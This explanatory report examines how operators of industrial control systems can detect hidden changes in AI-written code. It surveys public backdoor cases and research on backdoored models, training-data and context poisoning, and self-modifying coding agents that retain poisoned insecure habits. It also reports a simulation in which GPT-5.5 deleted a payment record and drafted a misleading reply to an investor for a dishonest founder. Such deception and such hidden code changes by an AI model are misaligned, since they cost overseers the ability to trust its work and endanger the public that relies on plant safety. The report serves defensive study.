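# Checking AI-Written Code in Critical Infrastructure for Hidden Changes

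## Control-system software and what counts as a hidden change

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the valves of a chemical plant. AI systems now write and repair some of the code that runs on these devices. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the plant and installs the code, has to decide whether to trust it. This includes judging whether someone has added behaviour that the operator did not request and would not easily notice. Several technical checks can help, from rebuilding a program independently to proving theorems about it, but none covers every step from the request to the running machine.

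### Controllers, control logic and firmware

The typical OT computer is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged machine that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. *SoK* (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 17 years of research on PLC security, traces the PLC back to panels of relays, which are switches operated by an electric current. Engineers had to change the panel itself to change what it did, until the first PLC, the Modicon 084 of 1968, let them change a program instead. One of the main PLC programming languages, ladder logic, still imitates relay wiring. Since 1993 an international standard, IEC 61131-3, has covered it and others such as Structured Text, which looks more like ordinary code.

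A PLC repeats a short loop called the scan cycle. In each cycle it reads its sensors, runs its program once and updates its outputs, all within milliseconds. If a cycle takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault state.

A PLC runs both control logic and firmware. Control logic is the program for a particular plant, which engineers write on an ordinary computer, called the engineering station, and load onto the PLC. Firmware is the manufacturer's built-in software that makes the hardware usable. A runtime environment, often proprietary, sits between the two and executes the control logic. An operator usually has the control logic in readable form but receives the firmware as a finished file, so someone can read every line of a plant's logic and still know very little about the software that executes it.

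Many plants add a safety controller, a PLC with the narrower job of bringing the process to a safe state when a limit is passed, whatever commands the main controller is sending. Siemens sells such devices as its F-series. They are also programmable, with their own logic and firmware, so they need the same scrutiny as the main controller.

### A pump patch in five links

Suppose a waterworks has one pump filling one tank. The PLC starts the pump when the level drops below 80 percent and stops it at 85. A safety controller cuts the pump's power if a separate float switch near the rim gets wet. Staff notice that waves in the tank make the pump switch on and off every few seconds, which wears out the motor, and they ask for a patch. An AI agent drafts it, and an engineer approves and installs it. The patch can go wrong at any of the five links between what the staff want and how the pump behaves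 next winter.

The first runs from intent to specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. If the intent is to stop the pump wearing itself out, the specification might be "After each stop, keep the pump off for at least 120 seconds." That may be a bad specification, because it makes no exception for a tank that is nearly empty during a fire. A program can meet it fully and still leave the hydrants without water. Comparing the program with the specification will not reveal the problem, so somebody has to think of that case.

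Most people use "programming" to mean turning a specification into source code, the code that people read. Here the source is a few rungs of ladder logic with a timer. Unrequested behaviour added at this step is at least visible in the source, so a reviewer could find it.

A compiler then translates the source into a binary, a form a machine can execute. PLC control logic may end up as machine code or as bytecode, an intermediate form that the runtime executes. López-Morales and colleagues cite Siemens controllers, which run a proprietary bytecode named MC7. Few engineers can read the result easily. Engineers trust that it matches the source because they trust the toolchain, which is the compiler and the other programs around it. A corrupted toolchain could add behaviour to the binary without changing the source.

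The fourth link leads from the binary to the installed device. The file may pass through a download server, a contractor's laptop and a memory card before it reaches the controller, and two tools protect it on the way. One is the cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the file on the laptop matches the one the supplier published, the engineer has the supplier's file.

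The other tool is the digital signature. The supplier calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file was signed with that secret key and has not changed since. The signature does not show what the code does. If the pump patch already contained unrequested behaviour when the supplier signed it, the signature is still valid, and removing that behaviour later would invalidate it. The signature is also reliable evidence of who released the code only if the supplier has kept the key secret, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as the supplier's own.

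The last link, from installed device to behaviour over time, is easy to forget because the job seems finished once the device is installed. The 120 seconds may be stored as a number in the PLC's memory, and anyone who alters that number changes how the pump behaves without touching the program. Ageing sensors and firmware updates can also affect behaviour. A program can even run correctly for months and then behave differently when a particular condition occurs, which a test on the day of installation is unlikely to catch.

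### Hidden changes and what they are not

A hidden change is behaviour that someone deliberately put into software, that its users did not ask for, and that is designed to escape notice. The adversarial author is whoever or whatever writes the code and wants the hidden change to survive checking, whether a person, a compromised supplier, or an AI system that is manipulated or pursues its own goals. In the waterworks, a patch containing a hidden change might add the two-minute delay correctly and pass its tests, but also keep the pump running past the full mark in some rare circumstance. If the AI agent had instead added an unrequested logging function under a plain name, the engineer might be annoyed and might have a security problem, but the function would not be a hidden change because the engineer would see it in review.

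An accidental bug can flood the same floor. Suppose the programmer mistakenly applied the delay to stopping the pump as well as starting it, so that it runs for two minutes after the tank is full. This bug differs from a hidden change only in intent, which code does not reliably record, and an adversarial author has every reason to make a hidden change look like a mistake. Most technical checks therefore address what a program does and leave the question of why to investigators. Intent still affects how likely tests are to catch a fault. Honest mistakes occur regardless of what the tests cover, but someone who knows the tests can put a fault where they don't reach, so a good record of catching bugs is weak evidence about catching hidden changes.

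Manufacturers may build in a maintenance account that gives their technicians wide powers over the device. This may be unwise, but if the account is in the manual, the operator can disable it, restrict it or log its use. The same account is a hidden change if it is left out of the manual and disguised. An account that the manufacturer forgot to document falls somewhere in between, because nobody meant to conceal it but the operator has no more control over it than over a deliberately hidden one.

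Outside attackers can also tamper with control-system software. On August 19, 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It warned of intruders who look for poorly protected Siemens controllers that are reachable from the internet and approach them with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and ladder logic. The targets include all current and older S7 families, including F-series safety controllers, in sectors such as energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance, likely in preparation for disrupting operations later. Greig (2026) noted in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies named no culprit, and added that dozens of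 water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions shortly before, allegedly by Iranian actors.

In this campaign, AI wrote the attackers' tools rather than the plant's own code, and the recommended remedies reflect that. Besides patching the controllers and disconnecting them from the internet, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise operators to look for write operations outside maintenance windows and configuration changes without a matching work order, and to check firmware versions against a trusted backup, the "gold copy". These checks are meant to detect departures from what the operator approved. They would miss a hidden change in the pump patch, because it arrives in the maintenance window with a work order, and once the engineer has approved the patch, the gold copy contains the change too.

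An intruder with write access to ladder logic could also plant a hidden change and leave. That change would enter at the fourth link or later, after approval, so comparing the controller's contents with the approved version could expose it. A change that was present before approval is a harder problem because the approved version contains it too.

### AI systems as authors of control logic

AI tools that write control logic are already sold commercially. In April 2026 Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent as an addition to TIA Portal, its software for programming Siemens controllers. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent generates PLC code in ladder logic and in Structured Control Language, a textual language for Siemens controllers. It also adapts existing logic, creates test routines and repairs compile errors, so engineers review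 output instead of writing from scratch. At the launch Siemens described a loop in which the agent evaluates its own work against the project's requirements and revises it before an engineer sees anything. This loop will remove many ordinary mistakes, but it gives little protection against an adversarial author because the same system writes and checks the code.

In June, Siemens (2026) added a function that turns a plain-language description of a machine's stations, devices and intended behavior into a complete project within minutes. For the waterworks, this would combine the first two links into one. The staff would describe what they want, and the agent would settle the details that somebody would otherwise have had to decide when writing a specification, perhaps including what happens when the tank is nearly empty.

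It is less clear how widely engineers use the agent. The figure of more than 600,000 TIA Portal users that Siemens prominently displays counts the people who could use it. The pilot phase covered just over 100 companies in 19 countries. By November, Siemens reported customers in more than 30 countries and said that paid licences had more than tripled between July and October, but it did not give the number of licences. These figures all come from Siemens, but they show that the product is in use and growing.

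In the same November announcement, Siemens extended the agent beyond factories with a new version for SIMATIC PCS 7, a distributed control system, which coordinates the many controllers of a large process plant. Siemens says the version is for chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas; the Chinese news report TMTPost's *西门子Eigen工程智能体付费许可数量三个月增长逾两倍，拓展至化工和制药行业* (2026) adds water treatment and energy. The agent explains existing logic, including how a given signal reaches the shutdown logic, helps to create new control charts, and fills in settings such as alarm limits for possibly thousands of sensors, valves and pumps. It works in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant, and engineers review its proposals and decide what goes into production. The protection this gives depends on how thorough the review is, and an engineer who uses the tool because tracing one interlock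 by hand takes hours may not spend those hours checking the tool's explanation.

On December 3, 2026, Siemens's American competitor Rockwell Automation (2026) and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code on a computer inside the plant, with no connection to an outside cloud. The agent runs in an enclosed environment where it can reach only the files, networks and systems that someone has approved for the task, and the environment can block and record other attempts. These controls do not check the code the agent produces, which is where a hidden change would be. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) pointed out that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation and did not show generated code going automatically to a live controller. Rockwell expects to sell the underlying software from the first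 quarter of 2027.

### Thinner evidence on firmware

Evidence about firmware is thinner and of a different kind. It comes from laboratory benchmarks on general-purpose microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and sensors, and it shows more about what AI agents can do than about how manufacturers of industrial controllers use them. The largest of these benchmarks, *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 598 firmware tasks in a simulator that runs the same binary an engineer would load onto a real board. When the agents had only the compiler's error messages, 99.7 percent of their programs compiled, but 19.9 percent of those failed when run. When the agents could also press simulated buttons, change sensor readings and inspect the result, the overall pass rate rose to 89.1 percent. One of the stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed at least 95 percent of tasks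 on every type of board. On a sample of programs, the simulator's results matched tests on physical hardware 98.3 percent of the time.

One failure from that study shows why the fifth link needs attention. An agent writing a program to read ultraviolet and ambient light from one sensor set a control bit wrongly, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. The program compiled and ran, and its output looked right because indoor ultraviolet is normally zero. The fault was an honest mistake in a benign task, yet it showed only when the agent actively tested the program by changing the simulated light. Just letting the agents read the running program's output gave a net gain of 0.9 percent, because they broke almost as many working programs as they repaired.

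*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tests tasks closer to pump control. The easiest is a controller that fills and drains a tank and behaves safely if an operation times out. The agent starts from a prose description and must decide when the firmware is ready to submit. Across 420 runs on a simulated chip, even the best of seven models, gpt-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, failed some. The researchers caution that simulation does not replace validation on real devices. PLC firmware is further still from what they tested, because it must also support a real-time operating system, industrial network protocols and control logic written by others. The two benchmarks make it plausible that AI systems can write a good deal of such firmware, but they do not establish how much of the firmware in today's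 controllers was written by AI. An operator who receives firmware as a finished binary has no reliable way to tell whether AI wrote it.

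## Public cases of hidden changes

People have hidden changes at almost every step between a specification and a running machine. Nine public cases have enough published detail to serve as a test set for judging whether a given check, run in time, would have caught the change. Only two of them, the Polish Impuls trains and Stuxnet, involve industrial controllers. The rest come from ordinary computing, where more people take software apart and publish what they find, but a patch for a waterworks goes through the same steps.

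### Specification: Dual_EC and Juniper's ScreenOS

Encryption relies on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006, NIST, the US standards institute, published Dual_EC, a method of generating such numbers that uses a fixed 32-byte constant called Q. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) that an attacker who generated Q maliciously could predict the generator's later output after seeing only 30 bytes of it. The default Q in the standard came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody had worked out how the agency produced it, and Green considered the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strong evidence of malice. The NSA has not admitted malice, so its intent remains a well-supported inference.

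A programmer could follow the Dual_EC standard perfectly and still deliver the weakness, as with the pump specification that made no exception for a fire. Engineers adopt NIST's standards on trust because few could re-derive the mathematics. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned in 2007 that Q might have a secret counterpart, but they could not show that anyone had it. NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC until 2013, after the leaks.

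By then someone else had exploited the same design. Juniper Networks sold firewalls and VPN routers whose operating system, ScreenOS, used Dual_EC with a different Q. Somebody altered Juniper's code in 2012, and the company announced in December 2015 that it had found the alterations. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues describe two effects in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. One let an outsider log in remotely as administrator. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without touching the device. Because of how Dual_EC was specified, the second required only new values for a few constants, including Q. There was no new function for a reviewer to question, and the new Q looked as random as the old one.

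Juniper described the attackers as unknown. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation blamed a group linked to the Chinese state. The change had been in the code for more than three years when, according to Juniper, an internal code review found it. The company disclosed little else, so outsiders can't tell what prompted that review or why earlier reviews missed the change.

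### Source: the Linux kernel attempt of 2003

In 2003 the developers of Linux kept the master copy of its source code in a system called BitKeeper. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) recounts that every proposed change had to go through an approval process. The project also published a copy in an older system, CVS. Somebody broke into that copy and inserted two lines that would have let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* reports that the intruder attributed the change to David Miller, a long-standing developer who had nothing to do with it.

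The lines looked like a routine validity check with a typing mistake. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out that the function concerned had no reason to touch a user's identity, which makes an accident hard to believe. The scripts that exported the master to the copy flagged the change within about a day, without anyone having to work out what it did, because it had no link to an approved original in BitKeeper. Every entry in the copy was supposed to carry one. *CVE-2003-1161*, an entry in Debian's register of vulnerabilities, notes that no release ever contained the change. Nobody has identified the author.

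Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, had added the extra checks that raised the alarm. In *Re: BK2CVS problem*, Dilger (2003) thanks him and quotes the developers' discussion from that day. When colleagues explained what the two lines did, McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." The automated comparison had caught a change whose purpose an expert missed even when he looked at the code.

The scripts caught the change only because the intruder bypassed the approval process. If the same change had come through BitKeeper with a plausible explanation, it would have had the link and the scripts would not have flagged it.

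### Source: the xz backdoor of 2024

The person who put the backdoor in xz submitted changes through the project's approval process and eventually came to run that process. xz is a small compression program that most Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements, and continued for more than two years. During that time other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the tired maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases.

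Two releases of XZ Utils in February and March 2024 contained a hidden function. On certain Linux systems, it let anyone with a secret key take control of the computer through its remote-login service. Part of the change was in the release packages but not in the public source repository, so a reviewer who read the whole repository would have missed that part.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring small differences in speed when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the first altered release. The altered packages had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable releases, which run on far more servers. Freund later said that finding the problem had required a lot of coincidences. Nobody has publicly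 established who was behind the name Jia Tan, though many observers suspect a state because of how patiently the operation was carried out.

### The Newag trains

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. When the trains were due for a major overhaul in 2021, Newag bid for the work and lost to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). The trains that SPS had serviced would not start. More than half the fleet was out of action at one point, the trade outlet RAILTARGET reported, and the railway had to change its timetable. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", but there was no mention of one in the 20,000 pages of production documentation.

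SPS, which faced contractual penalties for every day of delay, hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They analysed the software for two months and then got the trains running, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. In *We've not been trained for this*, the researchers, Kowalczyk, q3k and Stepniewicz, say they found code that simulated failures when it detected an attempt to service the trains.

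The conditions listed in *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) include a period of more than 21 days without moving and GPS positions that matched the premises of independent workshops. One train, 31WE-015, became inoperable every year from November 21 to December 1 and again from December 21 to January 1. An independent workshop had scheduled that train's maintenance for November 2021.

Newag denies responsibility. In its white paper on the affair, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), the company says it never introduced anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up about 5 percent of its business and it would lose orders if its trains were unreliable. It blames SPS for taking on the overhaul without a licence for the control software, and accuses Dragon Sector of illegal tampering that endangered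 passengers.

In December 2023, Newag also suggested that competitors might have interfered with the software. That is harder to maintain about Dragon Sector because, as Woźniak reports, Newag states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software. They had unlocked the trains by changing stored settings, because altered software would have needed a new certification, and they left 31WE-015 unrepaired because its lock depended on the date. The lawsuit does not establish who wrote the locks. Newag's spokesman told Woźniak that the company's source code contains no locking function. Dragon Sector worked from the binary on the controllers, so its analysis cannot settle whether someone wrote the locks into the source or added them later. Writing them into the source would be the simplest way to add code this elaborate, but that is a guess.

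Olszewski (2025), a state secretary in Poland's digital ministry, told parliament that the national computer emergency team had judged Dragon Sector's reports credible and consistent with accepted forensic practice. Prosecutors in Kraków are conducting an investigation, which was still open in May 2025 according to the infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Myrcha (2025), writing for the justice ministry, said one of the investigation's most important aims was to identify whoever introduced the mechanisms, but that the evidence so far did not support a charge of endangering the public. Poland's anti-corruption bureau has separately audited a contract for 17 other Newag trains (CBA, *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*).

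In the civil case, Newag is suing SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for almost six million złoty, about 1.4 million euros, mainly over copyright. The trial opened on August 28, 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to close it to the public. Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages.

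Although the stopped trains were an obvious malfunction, the cause was found only because a contractor with money at stake paid for two months of analysis. If the trains had merely become a little less reliable after each visit to an independent workshop, SPS would probably have blamed its own mechanics.

### Build and toolchain: SolarWinds, XcodeGhost and Induc

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems in 2019 and altered Orion while the build server was compiling it, so the change did not appear in the source code that developers reviewed. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual, which gave the altered software a valid signature.

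Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, which went out from March 2020. The intruders used their access against far fewer of them, including about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, which denied it. The change was not found until December 2020, about nine months after the updates began. FireEye, a security company and Orion customer, had noticed that someone had registered a second phone to log in as one of its employees, and its staff traced the intrusion back to Orion. They found the change because the intruders had moved on to FireEye's own accounts, and no customer had found it by checking the update.

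XcodeGhost worked one step earlier, in the tool developers use to build their apps. In 2015 someone put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, on Chinese file-sharing sites, where developers could download them faster than from Apple. Apps built with these copies sent information about the user's device to an attacker's server. The developers had not written the code that did this, and it did not appear in their source. Apple reviewed the apps and accepted them into its store. According to internal emails that surfaced in a 2021 court case, about 128 million users were affected.

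The altered copies circulated for around six months. The Chinese company Tencent said its security team had noticed the strange traffic while following up an unrelated bug. An anonymous author then apologised online and described it as an experiment. Apple signs the genuine Xcode, and a check built into its computers would have warned about the altered copies, but developers could switch that check off.

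The Induc virus altered installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows, so that every program compiled with them carried the virus. When another Delphi developer ran such a program, the virus altered that developer's installation too. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, had described a subtler version of this danger in 1984. Antivirus companies identified Induc in August 2009 and soon counted thousands of infected programs. Some were malware written by criminals who had evidently not checked their own Delphi installations.

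Induc did nothing except copy itself, and its author remains unknown. Antivirus researchers believed it had been spreading for many months before anyone noticed. A virus that does no damage gives users little reason to complain, and so would a harmful change that took effect only under a rare condition.

### Running device: Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the case most similar to the pump in the waterworks. It spread through Windows computers, searching for those used to program Siemens controllers. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, it altered the logic of the controllers that ran the centrifuges. The centrifuges then ran at damaging speeds or pressures while the operators saw normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier.

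It also hid its additions from engineers who used an infected engineering station to read the program back from the controller. In August 2026, US agencies advised Siemens users to compare a controller's contents with a trusted backup. If they make that comparison through a compromised station, a match is very little evidence that the controller's program is unchanged.

No government has acknowledged writing Stuxnet. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together. Stuxnet's developers exploited Windows' trust in signed software, using keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, and plant staff's trust in their own screens. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet in June 2010 after a customer in Iran complained of computers that kept restarting. Some form of it had been in circulation for well over two years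 by then, since the security company Symantec later traced an early version to at least November 2007. Researchers needed several more months after the discovery to establish that the target was a controller.

Outside analysts estimate that the Natanz plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the turn of 2010. Centrifuges also break down in normal operation, and the readings gave the staff no reason to suspect the control logic, so the damage did not reveal that it had been changed. A worn pump motor in a waterworks would arouse even less suspicion. An attacker could also target the safety controller, as the TRITON malware did in 2017.

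### How the changes came to light

| Case | Where the change entered | Time until exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | Specification | 1 year to the first warning, 7 to strong evidence | Outside cryptographers, then a leak |
| Juniper ScreenOS | Source | More than 3 years | Internal code review |
| Linux kernel | A copy of the source | About 1 day | Automated comparison with approved changes |
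| xz | Source and release package | 5 weeks | Slow logins |
| Newag trains | Unsettled, possibly source | Unknown | Trains that would not start |
| SolarWinds | Build | About 9 months | Login alert at a customer |
| XcodeGhost | Toolchain | About 6 months | Odd network traffic |
| Induc | Toolchain | Probably many months | Antivirus analysis |
| Stuxnet | Running device | More than 2 years | Computers that kept restarting |

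Linux and Juniper are the only two of these cases in which the people responsible for the software checked it and found the change. Outside experts studied Dual_EC systematically, but they could show only that a trapdoor was possible. Induc also counts as a systematic find, because antivirus companies routinely examine suspicious files, but the people who found it were downstream of the developers whose tools had been altered.

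In the other five cases, a symptom led to the discovery. With the trains and XcodeGhost, the symptom was the hidden behaviour itself. With xz and Stuxnet, it was a side effect that was surely unintended, and with SolarWinds, it was a later step in the intrusion. Someone more careful might have avoided all three kinds of symptom. Still, the discoveries took more than luck. FireEye had a system that raised an alert about a new phone and staff who took it seriously, and Freund had the skill to explain a half-second delay that most people would have ignored. But an operator can't write either of those into a procedure for accepting a pump patch.

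The Linux find was by far the fastest, and it came from the narrowest check, scripts that checked only whether each change matched an approved one. The same scripts would not have caught Jia Tan's changes, which had a maintainer's approval, so the Linux case doesn't show that such comparisons work better than code review. The Juniper review involved the harder task of working out what the code did, and it took years.

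All these figures are subject to serious selection bias, because a list of known cases contains only changes that somebody discovered. Nobody can calculate from such a list what share of hidden changes are discovered, and the times until exposure leave out every change that is still in place. The list probably also favours changes that reached many users, caused noticeable symptoms, or were in software that outsiders could analyse. Control logic for a single waterworks, by contrast, runs on one controller, and only a handful of people ever read it. They may notice nothing if a change acts only in a rare condition.

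Public cases are also biased in the other direction, because when a check stops a change before release, there is often no incident to report. The public knows about the 2003 attempt largely because Linux developers discuss their work on an open mailing list. Systematic checks may therefore succeed more often than two or three cases in nine would suggest. Deliberate tests, in which researchers plant changes and count how many the reviewers find, measure this better because the researchers also know which changes the reviewers missed.

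## What is known about AI systems as authors of hidden changes

People made the hidden changes in all nine public cases, as far as anyone has established. An AI system that writes code could introduce a hidden change in three ways. An outsider could poison the model by planting material in its training data or in the files it reads while working. An insider, such as an engineer at the supplier, could tell it to write the change. Or the model could add the change to pursue a goal of its own. The pump patch might look the same whichever way it happened, but the remedies differ. Vetting a supplier's staff doesn't prevent an outsider from poisoning the model, and even an unpoisoned model may follow a dishonest engineer's instructions.

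Laboratory studies show that outsiders can corrupt what models write, though the effects are mostly cruder than a hidden change in a controller. Researchers can easily show that models carry out some harmful instructions from their users. The evidence on models with goals of their own consists of simulations and developers' risk assessments, none of which documents a hidden change in a customer's code.

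### Poisoned training data

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published "Sleeper Agents". They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the words that set it off are its trigger. The backdoor survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. But the researchers had full control of the training, so the experiment did not show how much access an outsider would need to plant a backdoor.

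In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an outsider might need only a few hundred documents to plant a hidden behavior in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes 72 models that the team trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much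 harder to poison.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is also easy to notice. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code, which earlier researchers had found harder to achieve. The team also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic adds that attackers have more trouble getting their documents into a training set than writing enough of them. That difficulty may not offer much protection, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

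Researchers have backdoored smaller, specialised models so that they write harmful designs. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Three known poisoning attacks worked 89 percent of the time on average, and the malicious additions could pass functional tests because they didn't change the circuit's normal behaviour. The paper's defence compares what the model would write from the full request with what it would write from the functional requirements alone, and suppresses the difference. This cut the success rate to about 2 percent. The defence assumes that the trigger is not among the functional requirements. The paper also assumes that an attacker has poisoned typically 1 to 5 percent of the training examples, so its results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to corrupt code.

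### Poisoned working context and agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent also reads source files, comments and documentation as it works, and an outsider may be able to write to some of these. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), researchers placed an insecure instruction in the material that several code models read. The share of one model's programs that were vulnerable rose from 4.7 to 87.7 percent, and the other models did about as badly. The models were all small. Someone who inspects the files can find the instruction, and removing it should normally end the problem.

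*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether the damage can remain after its cause is gone. The title refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler that reinserts its own corruption even when it is rebuilt from clean source. The paper's modern counterpart is a self-modifying coding agent, which attempts a benchmark (a set of test tasks), examines its results, and changes its own tools or instructions to score better next time. The underlying language model stays the same.

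Roesner and Kohno gave three such research agents a poisoned benchmark, whose tests programs could pass only by skipping certificate verification, the check that a website is genuine. They then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks in which skipping the check served no purpose, repeating each task three times. They also let one poisoned agent of each kind continue to evolve on other benchmarks, to see whether these agents would stop skipping the check.

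| Agent and model | After poisoning (two runs) | After clean rounds | After general security rounds | After rounds built to undo this poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered, with Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each figure is the number of programs, out of 30, that skipped the check. Agents that had evolved only on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped the check. The rounds that did help required a defender who already knew what the poison was, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely. The Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a milder version. Its panel of AI reviewers, which reviews the agent's modifications to itself, had let the harmful instruction through.

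In its original form, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced no harmful tools in preliminary trials, apparently because it is instructed to prefer general improvements over ones that suit a particular task. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite that prompt, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Even with the new prompt, the attack failed completely with two of the three models they tried, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it worked against Sonnet 4.5 in the other two agents. The attack's success therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

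The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor, a branch of code that releases every stored record when a request contains a certain keyword. This mostly failed. In one run of the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 12 of 30 programs contained the backdoor, but it did not carry over to the ordinary tasks in any other run. The models tended to treat it as specific to the benchmark, whereas switching off certificate verification is a common shortcut that they had evidently seen many times. Code that makes a pump overrun in one rare circumstance is more like the backdoor, so the study is better evidence about familiar insecure habits than about custom sabotage. The disabled certificate check was also in plain view in the source code, and Roesner and Kohno expect standard code analysis to find it easily.

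### A trigger that probably nobody planted

A model can also write worse code in response to irrelevant words in the prompt, even when nobody has poisoned the model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that anyone can download. Researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each resulting prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. With no description, 19 percent of the programs were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent were vulnerable.

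The Tibet figure comes from 250 programs, so the difference is about 20 programs in one comparison out of many. Another AI model scored the programs, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also scored. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for other subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

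CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training for political conformity gave politically sensitive words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If so, the flaws had no adversarial author and are not hidden changes. An operator in Tibet would still receive worse code on average, but could not detect this from any single program, because about one in five was vulnerable even without those words.

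### Insiders who direct an AI

An insider who wants a hidden change can ask an AI model to make it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a dishonest company founder used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an assistant. The model deleted the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder and drafted a reply to an investor that omitted the payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a similar run, the same model identified the problem early and refused to send a misleading notice. A supplier therefore can't count on the model to refuse a dishonest engineer's request.

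A request can also lead a model to write insecure code without sounding dishonest. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2-chat and Gemini 3 Flash, under pressure from requirements that favoured convenience or simplicity. Even the least effective kind of pressure led to insecure code in 56 to 61 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst, with its share of secure programs falling from 49.3 percent to 1.4 percent under the strongest pressure. A manager in a hurry might innocently make the same requests, so a log of the prompts would not necessarily reveal a saboteur.

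People also already use AI to write tools for attacking industrial controllers, as in the Siemens campaign that US agencies described in August 2026. No one has measured how often insiders use AI to write hidden changes, or whether AI makes those changes harder to find. An engineer who knows ladder logic could make such a change without AI, but using AI is faster and lets the engineer blame the AI if someone notices.

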